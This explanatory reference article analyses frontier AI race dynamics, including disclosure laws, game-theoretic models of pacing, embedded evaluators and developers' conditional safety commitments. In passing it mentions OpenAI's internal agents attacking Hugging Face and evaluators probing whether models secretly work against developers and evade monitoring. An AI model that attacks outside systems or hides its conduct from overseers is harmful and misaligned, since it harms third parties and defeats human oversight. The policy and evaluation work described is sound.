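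Surprise is harmful because preparation takes time. Delaney and Acharya suggest using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get anything similar. That is possible only if the developer tells those firms about the model. A government that first learns of a dangerous capability through an accident will have to respond in days, and it may overreact. Delaney and Acharya cite nuclear power as a warning, since two serious accidents led to rules so strict that they stalled new construction in the United States for decades.

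Bostrom and Kokotajlo disagree less than they may seem to, because Bostrom worries mainly about rivals obtaining a developer's methods, and outsiders can check for danger without learning those methods. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, proposes such checks in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It would work with a developer to analyse the developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI speeds up its research. The public would then see the evidence. METR lists two rounds of risk assessment in 2026, one in February and March and another from August to October. It accepts no payment for this work, but it depends on developers for access, so a company with something to hide could refuse.

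The real conflict between the two arguments is over capabilities. The public cannot prepare for an ability it does not know about, but disclosing the ability to the public also reveals it to rivals.

### Does hiding a lead calm rivals?

A leader that hides its progress might hope that rivals will keep working at the same pace. This works only if the secret lasts and rivals underestimate the leader when they hear nothing.

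In Song and Zhao's model of research races, a rival may take a competitor's silence as a sign that the problem is unsolvable and quit. But few leading AI developers now doubt that the next generation of models will be better than the last, so they are more likely to think a silent competitor has something that isn't ready for release than that it has found nothing that works.

The classic case of silence revealing a secret comes from the history of the Soviet atomic bomb. In 1940, the physicist Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. Early in 1942, Flyorov, by then serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for reactions to the discovery. He found none, and he noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April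 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one.

It is less certain how much his letter changed. Soviet spies had been reporting on the British project since 1941, so the government did not have to rely on gaps in a journal for evidence. It approved a small programme in the autumn of 1942 and made the bomb an urgent national priority only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. Secrecy had failed to hide the project's existence, but the Soviet response was much stronger once the bomb had been used publicly.

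The physicists' silence was revealing because they had published so much before. To use invented figures, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance its rival has made a breakthrough. A rival with a breakthrough would stop publishing 70% of the time, and one without would stop 20% of the time for other reasons. If the rival stops, the estimate rises to 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.16), or 47%. If the rival had never published anything, its silence would be equally likely with or without a breakthrough, and the estimate would stay at 20%.

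AI companies that already hide their methods reveal little by continuing to do so, and a developer that wanted to conceal a future breakthrough would have to become secretive well before it had one. Other signals are harder to hide, such as suddenly cancelling a release, moving staff or ordering many more chips, and these will make rivals wonder why.

Rivals left to guess may also guess too high, as the US Air Force did about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. Soviet boasting encouraged that mistake, but secrecy about the real numbers let it last. Similarly, a developer that fears losing everything may plan for the largest lead its rival could plausibly have rather than the most likely one.

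A lead seems hard to hide for long in today's industry. More than two dozen people discussed the unreleased models with one reporter, and the companies have shown off mathematical proofs the models produced. Rivals therefore know that stronger systems exist, but not how strong or how safe they are. That is enough to worry them, but they still can't tell whether the race is close.

Developers may not wait for news of a rival's advance, since OpenAI was presumably far along with GPT-5.2 before Google released Gemini 3. No experiment or natural comparison isolates how AI developers react to a concealed lead. The available cases suggest that concealment can delay a rival's burst of effort, as it may have done before Hiroshima, but does not lead competitors to relax if they already expect progress.

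### What the law requires developers to disclose

Developers no longer decide entirely for themselves what to keep secret. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their main duties for the largest developers are as follows.

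| Law | What the public receives | What only officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework; a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; regular summaries of catastrophic risk from models in internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
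| EU, AI Act | A summary of the content used for training | Technical documents on request; reports of serious incidents; notice that a model has reached, or will reach, a set amount of training computation |

The American laws mainly concern safety. California lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. The EU requires more disclosure about methods, since developers must publish a summary of their training data. Developers were least open about this subject in the transparency index.

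None of the three requires a company to tell the public how capable its best unreleased model is. California comes closest with its summaries of risk from internal use, but these go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. The EU's notice can arrive before a release, because a company must give it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. But most of the EU's duties apply to models offered on the European market, and lawyers can dispute how far they apply to a model that a company only uses internally.

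Reporting to officials avoids some of the danger that Bostrom described, since a state agency can learn of a risky internal model without the disclosure helping a competitor. It also addresses part of a complaint that Delaney and Acharya made in August 2025, a month before California's governor signed SB 53, that policymakers were "flying blind" about internal systems. But a confidential report doesn't help a rival that overestimates the leader, or one that is about to repeat the leader's accident.

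Legal pressure seems to affect what companies publish. Wan and colleagues found the most disclosure on subjects that regulation or ordinary product practice already covers, such as rules for acceptable use. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for AI models scored slightly higher than others, though they may have been more open before they signed. The quality of what officials receive is harder to judge because, in California, the developer writes its own summary of the risks from its internal models, and SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check it.

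## Slowing down together: what each developer must see of the other

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange at the start of *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), the first of their two models of firms that share a danger. Neither model includes enforcement. A firm slows down only if doing so is in its interest, which depends on how soon each firm finds out what the other is doing.

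### When two firms hold back without an agreement

In their second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), firms choose speeds of up to one while safety advances at a fixed rate g. In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ whenever the more capable firm is above the safety level. As before, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit.

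If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but each runs the risk λ. Both therefore do better by racing if λ is smaller than that extra growth. If the rival will race regardless, a leader that slows from full speed to g gives up growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the risk until the rival catches up. Slowing for a while is better for the leader if λ is larger than (1 − g)α.

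| Hazard λ | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The middle region exists because a rival's progress hurts the other firm. Its width is (1 − g)β, so if β were zero, the two cutoffs would be the same. In that region both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. Where the hazard rises with the distance above safety, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant hazard and use the same cutoffs.

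Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. At g = 0.8 they fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.45, racing is the only possible outcome when safety advances at 0.5, and pacing is the only possible outcome when it advances at 0.8. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily above the safety level, a race is still possible even when safety advances at close to the firms' top speed.

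The firms also have to start slowing down in time. If capability is already far above the safety level, a leader races forever, because during a long wait it would lose growth and still be exposed to the danger. *Racing to Ruin* finds a related problem when risks remain after development stops. In that case, a firm weighs only how much its next advance adds to the danger, and a higher background risk makes it race for longer because it has less future profit to protect.

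### The leader waits and the follower races

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader holds back. Suppose the leader is exactly at the safety level with a capability of 0.2, the follower has 0.1, and safety advances at 0.5. The leader moves at 0.5 and the follower at 1, so the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Both then advance at 0.5 from then on and never face any risk.

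A leader that is already above the safety level may have to pause completely until either safety or its rival catches up. In some cases it does better to race a little further before pausing. If the firms are tied and not too far above the safety level, both pause.

Fudenberg and Koh note that waiting is less attractive to the leader if the follower slows down. In the example, a follower moving at a speed of 0.75 instead of 1 would take twice as long to catch up, so the leader would have to hold back for twice as long. A follower that reacted to a rival's lead with caution could therefore prolong the race in this model.

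That conclusion depends on the assumption of frontier hazard. If a close follower's system is nearly as dangerous as the leader's, the follower's sprint is dangerous too. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that this would also make it harder to stop first, because a firm that stops makes it safer for its rival to continue and may embolden it.

The arrangement is most at risk when the follower catches up with the leader. The follower has been developing at full speed and now has to slow down, and the former leader has given up its advantage expecting the follower to do so. From then on, each firm needs to know how fast the other is developing AI.

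### How much delay pacing can survive

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees the other's capability immediately. They then add a deployment lag, L, so that a new AI model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after L has passed.

Two firms start level and both hold their speed to a fraction g of the maximum. If one secretly moves to top speed, its rival discovers this only after a time L, then races at top speed forever. Since both now move equally fast, the rival can never close the gap of (1 − g)L. Fear of a permanent race deters both firms from cheating, but a longer lag makes cheating more profitable before that race begins.

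With the values in the table above and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 1 ÷ (3 − 0.5), or 0.4. Cheating is worth

1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)].

The formula is the paper's, applied to a constant hazard. The numbers are this reference's own calculation.

| Hazard | Value of cheating if noticed at once | Value of cheating if never noticed | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
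|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any |

At a hazard of 0.75, a developer that cheats earns more than it would by pacing only if the lag before its rival notices is longer than about 0.27. By then, its lead is large enough to keep its profit about 14% higher than in a level race. At a hazard of 1 or more, cheating earns no more than pacing, however long it stays hidden.

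These units are not calendar time. If one unit were a year, a discount rate of 3 would mean firms value income a year from now at 5% of the same income today. If one unit were ten years, the discount rate would be a more believable 30% a year and the lag of 0.27 would be 2.7 years, but the profits of two racing firms would grow by only about 10% a year. The 0.27 is therefore not comparable to the number of months OpenAI or Anthropic keeps a model to itself.

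The direction of the result is more useful than its size. Firms need to see each other's progress quickly when the danger is moderate, but hardly need to see it at all when the danger is very high. However, firms act on the hazard they believe in. A company that puts the hazard at 0.4 will race even if its rival puts it at 2 and tells the company everything.

In the model, a system cannot cause a disaster until its owner deploys it. That assumption fits the events of 2026 badly, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's internal tests. If internal systems are dangerous, a developer that cheats risks a disaster before it earns anything. This makes cheating less tempting, but it also means everyone else faces the same risk without knowing about it.

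### When a firm that stops cannot start again

*Racing to Ruin* assumes instead that each firm develops at full speed until it stops, and that it can never resume after stopping. The danger comes from the more advanced firm's development and ends once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point where a firm would want to stop even if its rival had already frozen its technology. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

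The limit can disappear when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. In an example by Fudenberg and Koh, word of a stop arrives after a random delay. If the delay averages more than 15 units of time, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops racing, and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped first would lose ground while its rival kept racing, and would still face the danger. With faster news, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. They still overshoot the limit because each prefers the other to stop first, but they overshoot it by less as the delay shrinks.

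The firms may also doubt each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival is either rational or of a type that never stops, whatever it learns. If a firm in the same example sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, their formulas give its options the following values, per unit of its current profit.

| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Stop when a rational rival would also stop | Keep racing until it sees that the rival has stopped | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Race forever against a racing rival |
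|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With an average delay of 4, two rational firms that expect each other to stop now will both do so. With a delay of 2, a firm loses so little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped that waiting is worth slightly more than stopping now (1.53 against 1.51), so each waits for the other. Neither will stop first, because that is worth 0.95 and racing is worth 1.18, so endless racing is the only equilibrium. With a delay of 0.5, a firm that stops first is seen to have stopped soon enough that stopping first is worth more than racing, and a rational rival will follow.

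Faster detection can therefore hurt before it helps, but only in a narrow range of cases. By the same formulas, it leaves endless racing as the sole outcome only when each firm sees between about a 7% and a 12% chance that the other is rational. Above that range, faster detection doesn't have this effect, and below about 5%, even instant detection can't prevent endless racing. The percentages would change with other profits and risks, but better monitoring seems most likely to backfire among rivals that trust each other very little.

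A company can build trust by stopping where others can see it. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 was temporary and followed an accident of its own, but it gave rivals evidence that OpenAI is sometimes willing to stop.

AI developers can restart a training run, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which firms can change speed, describes them better than a model in which stopping is permanent. Each firm therefore needs to learn quickly that its rival has sped up, whereas if stopping were permanent, it would need to learn that its rival had stopped.

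### The calls for pacing

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,386 of them signed. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it called on Washington to back international work on tools for pacing. Companies can't rely on such tools to slow down until the tools exist.

Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for slowing capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". This is close to what pacing means in the model. Business Standard reports that he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to improve alignment.

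Anthropic's CEO proposes three steps, summarised in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. First, developers would admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where necessary. The third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, would be much harder, and might include a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

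Anthropic can take the first step alone, but it can't pace alone for long. If evaluators report only on Anthropic, OpenAI can tell whether Anthropic has sped up, but Anthropic can't tell whether OpenAI has. Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier", but his reply mattered mainly because he also said that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms.

Musk wrote "Dario is right" and shared an interview from July in which he had suggested that developers review each other's models before release. That would let rivals see a new model sooner, but it would give them an early chance to copy it. He later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding models back may prevent misuse, but it lengthens the deployment lag. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain unless someone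 can see what the company has built internally.

Hassabis called Amodei's essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own plan for a standards body, which might eventually coordinate a slowdown as well as test models before release. Testing that late is a weakness if the aim is to let rivals see each other's progress. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A test shortly before release would also show rivals a model's progress only slightly sooner than the release itself.

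Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation. He argues that the danger depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and is not a matter of fixed odds. Fudenberg and Koh leave this out, since neither firm in their model can make safety advance faster. If developers used the time they gained to speed up safety work, pacing would become easier to sustain, for the same reason that the cutoffs fell when g rose from 0.5 to 0.8.

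### What evaluators have been allowed to see

Outside assessors had already worked inside OpenAI before Amodei wrote. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a trial from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit group that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher. The two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

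Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. This matters to rivals too, because a report from a business partner is weaker proof that Anthropic is pacing.

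By mid-October, METR also had employee-level access at Anthropic, according to comments by security vendors in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. One vendor objected, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and compared the six with the much larger teams of examiners who work permanently inside big banks.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

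Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), sets out four questions, including whether training rewards this behaviour and whether anyone could detect it. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's public reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how these removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

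These terms are better than those of the summer trial, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that they fall short of the access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a voluntary accord that several developers signed at the White House in late September and did not mention Altman's pledge.

For pacing, what the evaluators study is a bigger limitation than how much access they have. METR and Apollo are checking whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether its monitoring would catch them. These checks are necessary, but Anthropic would not learn from the results how capable OpenAI's best internal model is or how fast it is improving. At the end of November 2026, evaluators had made both companies somewhat more open about safety but had probably done little to shorten the lag that matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

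### What an evaluator could report without giving away methods

An evaluator could tell rivals how far and how fast a company has advanced without sharing its code, training data or techniques. It could publish the score of the company's best internal model on a test that every developer takes, and the date the model reached that score. It could also report whether the company has begun a new large training run, and roughly how much computing power it has used since the last report.

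OpenAI may already have taken a small step in this direction. Mowshowitz welcomes its later release of data on the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text, so a falling figure indicates progress but reveals little about what caused it. Two companies' figures are comparable only if both companies calculate them in the same way on the same text.

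Scores alone may be too imprecise to reveal a breach quickly. Suppose two developers agreed to halve their pace on Epoch AI's index, from 14 points a year to 7, and one secretly went back to 14. After five and a half months, it would be about 3.2 points above the agreed path. That is roughly the margin of error Epoch AI gives for Claude Fable 5, so a rival could hardly be sure of the breach before then. An evaluator inside the company could run more tests to narrow the error, or could see that a large training run had started.

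In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms measure each other's progress perfectly and respond to any breach by racing forever. If real companies followed this rule, a statistical fluke could start a permanent race. A milder response, such as suspending the agreement for three months and asking the evaluator to check again, would do less damage after a false alarm but would also deter breaches less.

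A published score can show rivals that a capability is possible. It can also reveal that a race is close, which in some of the earlier race models leads both sides to choose less safety. A yes-or-no answer avoids much of this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific claims about safety and that evaluators publicly confirm or refute them. The same method could work for speed. A developer would claim that none of its internal models is above an agreed level, and the evaluator would report whether that is true. Rivals would learn whether the developer had kept to the limit, but not how close its models were to it.

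The Straits Times reports that companies fear evaluators might carry secrets to competitors, which explains the escorts and the borrowed devices. METR has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could leak secrets between them, but it is also unusually well placed to compare the two companies and publish only the result. The companies' right to redact would need care, because if a company could remove the answer to a yes-or-no question about its speed, its rival would take the blank as a no.

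### The cartel objection

Several critics see pacing as a cartel, the usual name for competitors who agree to produce less. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would stifle new companies, because only large ones can afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. The article's claim that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion is doubtful, though, because Tom's Guide describes that sum as the minimum each company expects to invest in AI safety over five years.

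Karpf (2026) raises a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the industry should not police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

The model's pacing equilibrium limits only the most advanced firm and lets everyone behind it develop at full speed, which partly answers the objection about small companies. A limit on frontier capability would therefore help smaller developers catch up. Audits and paperwork that apply to every developer would make catching up harder, since they cost a small company a larger share of its income. Whether pacing protects the incumbents depends on which of these a government or an industry body adopts.

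Fudenberg and Koh also give the critics some support. At a hazard of 0.9, each firm's profits are worth 0.40 if both pace and about 0.34 if both race. The firms gain by avoiding a disaster, but the model leaves out customers, who might have to wait longer for better products. For some other values, each firm earns more if the two take turns at risky development than if both pace safely. Cooperation that suits the developers may therefore be less safe than the public would want, which is a reason for outsiders to set the limit.

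Antitrust law is a further obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a defence much like the one AI companies would need. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify such a ban by arguing that competition is dangerous.

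The EU treaty prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", though it allows some exceptions for agreements that promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Those companies had colluded to make a product less clean than it could have been, so a court might treat AI developers more leniently if they slowed down to make theirs safer. The developers would still risk a large fine.

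Two firms can each slow down because of what they see the other doing, without agreeing to anything. Pacing in the model works this way, and American law generally permits it. But competition authorities look closely at rivals who exchange information, particularly when it is recent, detailed and private. The openness that lets two developers trust each other to pace would also help two cartel members check that neither was cheating. A short public report from an independent evaluator is probably safer legally than a private exchange of test scores, and it also lets everyone else see what the companies are doing.

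A law requiring pacing would avoid most of these difficulties, since companies that obey a common rule have not conspired. Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective method, because it also binds companies that would refuse to cooperate. Such regulation would not bind developers in China, which are about seven months behind on Epoch AI's index. In the two-firm model, a follower that far behind is free to race until it catches up. An American leader that waited for it would then need to see what was happening inside a Chinese company.

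## Rules that developers have tied to what rivals do

No law yet requires developers to pace themselves, but some have written their own rules that depend on what competitors do. OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to building AGI. It has also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system with weaker ones. Anthropic has committed to delay when it has a significant lead. These rules are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them.

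### OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. The Charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race that left no time for safety. It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

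OpenAI did not say who would judge a rival's values, its care over safety or its chance of success. Under the Charter, the size of the rival's lead hardly matters. A rival well ahead of OpenAI but ten years from AGI would not qualify, while one slightly ahead might if it were close to AGI. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of success within two years, with a constant monthly hazard, and OpenAI always trails it by three months. OpenAI then has about a 45% chance over the same period. Read literally, the Charter would require OpenAI to give up its own programme even though its prospects were almost as good as the rival's.

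In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. It therefore planned to compete at the cutting edge until it stepped aside. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited the promise as one way it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

OpenAI's newer principles no longer include the Charter's promise, as Euronews (2026) reported in April. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring. Helping a single project finish first fits badly with that view. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and OpenAI is not known to have formally withdrawn it, but a rival would be unwise to count on the promise.

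### OpenAI's option to relax its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. The version of April 2025 has a clause about rivals, which OpenAI summarised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would have to meet four conditions:

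- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The reasoning is that strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But attackers may try more than one model. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, the rival's block 80%, and the two fail independently. An attacker who sends one request to each has a 21% chance of getting help (1 − 0.99 × 0.80). If OpenAI's safeguards block only 85%, the chance rises to 32%, even though OpenAI is still stricter than the rival. To meet the condition on overall risk, OpenAI would often have to stay far stricter than the rival.

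Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The obvious fear is a race to the bottom. If every careful developer had the same clause, it would still require each to stay stricter than a careless rival, but all of them could lower their safeguards towards that rival's, and lower them again if the rival cut its own further.

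In August 2026, OpenAI announced a revision of the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the rewrite as in progress. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out new rules for isolating and monitoring models during training but does not mention the adjustment clause. Two weeks later, when OpenAI classed Astra as having critical cyber capabilities, its announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. In November, OpenAI described further changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI is not known to have replaced the adjustment clause, so the clause presumably still applies.

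### Anthropic's duty to wait when it is ahead

Anthropic said its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, implicitly required it to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and added an appendix of commitments about competitors.

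Anthropic's commitment for when it is in the lead applies if it has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model." Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed to meet this requirement, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." The commitment does not specify how many months make a lead significant.

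Anthropic's models must count as highly capable to trigger this commitment, so being first on a public index would not be enough. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, they count as highly capable if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also count if AI progress has become twice as fast as both the rate otherwise expected and the fastest sustained rate reached without much help from AI, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies effective training resources by 9, and a year at twice the rate of progress would multiply them by 81.

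Anthropic also made commitments that apply when competitors are careful. If every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can. If one competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

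Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that the total risk depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports a further reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, because doing so could lead to burdensome precautions or a pause. That criticism is fair, but the new policy gives Anthropic a similar incentive not to conclude that it has a significant lead, because that conclusion could oblige it to delay.

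Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression. One reader, commenting on the article, cited an earlier description of such commitments, under which a developer would delay "if needed" until its precautions were ready. The reader thought it would be odd if that had carried an unspoken exception if rivals did not delay, but also noted a later passage about the danger that only responsible developers would comply.

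Even if Karnofsky is right about the old wording, Anthropic gave up the pledge before the situation it feared had occurred. It could have kept the pledge and added an exception that applied only if a rival was pulling ahead without adequate protections.

Critics also question how much Anthropic would lose by falling behind. Amodei argues that a company can do more to pull others towards better safety practices when it leads, though he adds in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can still do so. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's approach also induces others to race towards superintelligence, and stresses that a company can improve others' practices from second place. To the extent that this is true, Anthropic would lose less influence by pausing than the case for the rewrite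 implies.

Anthropic (2026) has since softened the impression that it will pause only when ahead, clarifying in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. In Version 3.4, it promises to "strongly consider pausing" in cases that the commitments about competitors do not cover, which leaves the decision with the company. The rules could change again, because Anthropic plans a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

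### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind reasoned much as Anthropic did. It wrote that some precautions lose much of their value unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others follow similar rules. This lets Google DeepMind do less if rivals do less, and unlike OpenAI, it does not make staying stricter than rivals a condition of doing so.

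Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, has a less obvious link to rivals. Its most serious risk level is for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's released model already makes the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable it. The main limits in xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 do not depend on what rivals do, because they are based on tests of xAI's own models. For example, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests that xAI has restricted.

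### A rival three months ahead

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each judge that the same rival is three months ahead and has released its model with weaker safeguards than theirs.

| Rule | What it requires | Who decides | Evidence needed about the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Probably nothing, because weak safeguards suggest that the rival is not safety-conscious | Not specified | Its values, its care over safety and its chance of building AGI soon |
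| OpenAI's adjustment clause | Nothing, but OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it meets the four conditions | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | That its system is high-risk and lacks comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic's lead commitment | Nothing, because Anthropic is behind | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model |

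None of the three rules requires either company to become more careful. Under the adjustment clause, OpenAI could become less careful because of the rival's safeguards, but not because of the three-month lead. This clause is the easiest to apply because OpenAI could test a released model's refusals itself. But it couldn't see everything the rival does to detect misuse, such as monitoring accounts and banning users.

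Under these rules, followers would have more obligations if the leader were careful. OpenAI's Charter could require it to assist a rival that had strong safeguards and was close to AGI. If all competitors with highly capable models were careful, Anthropic would have to match their precautions or delay.

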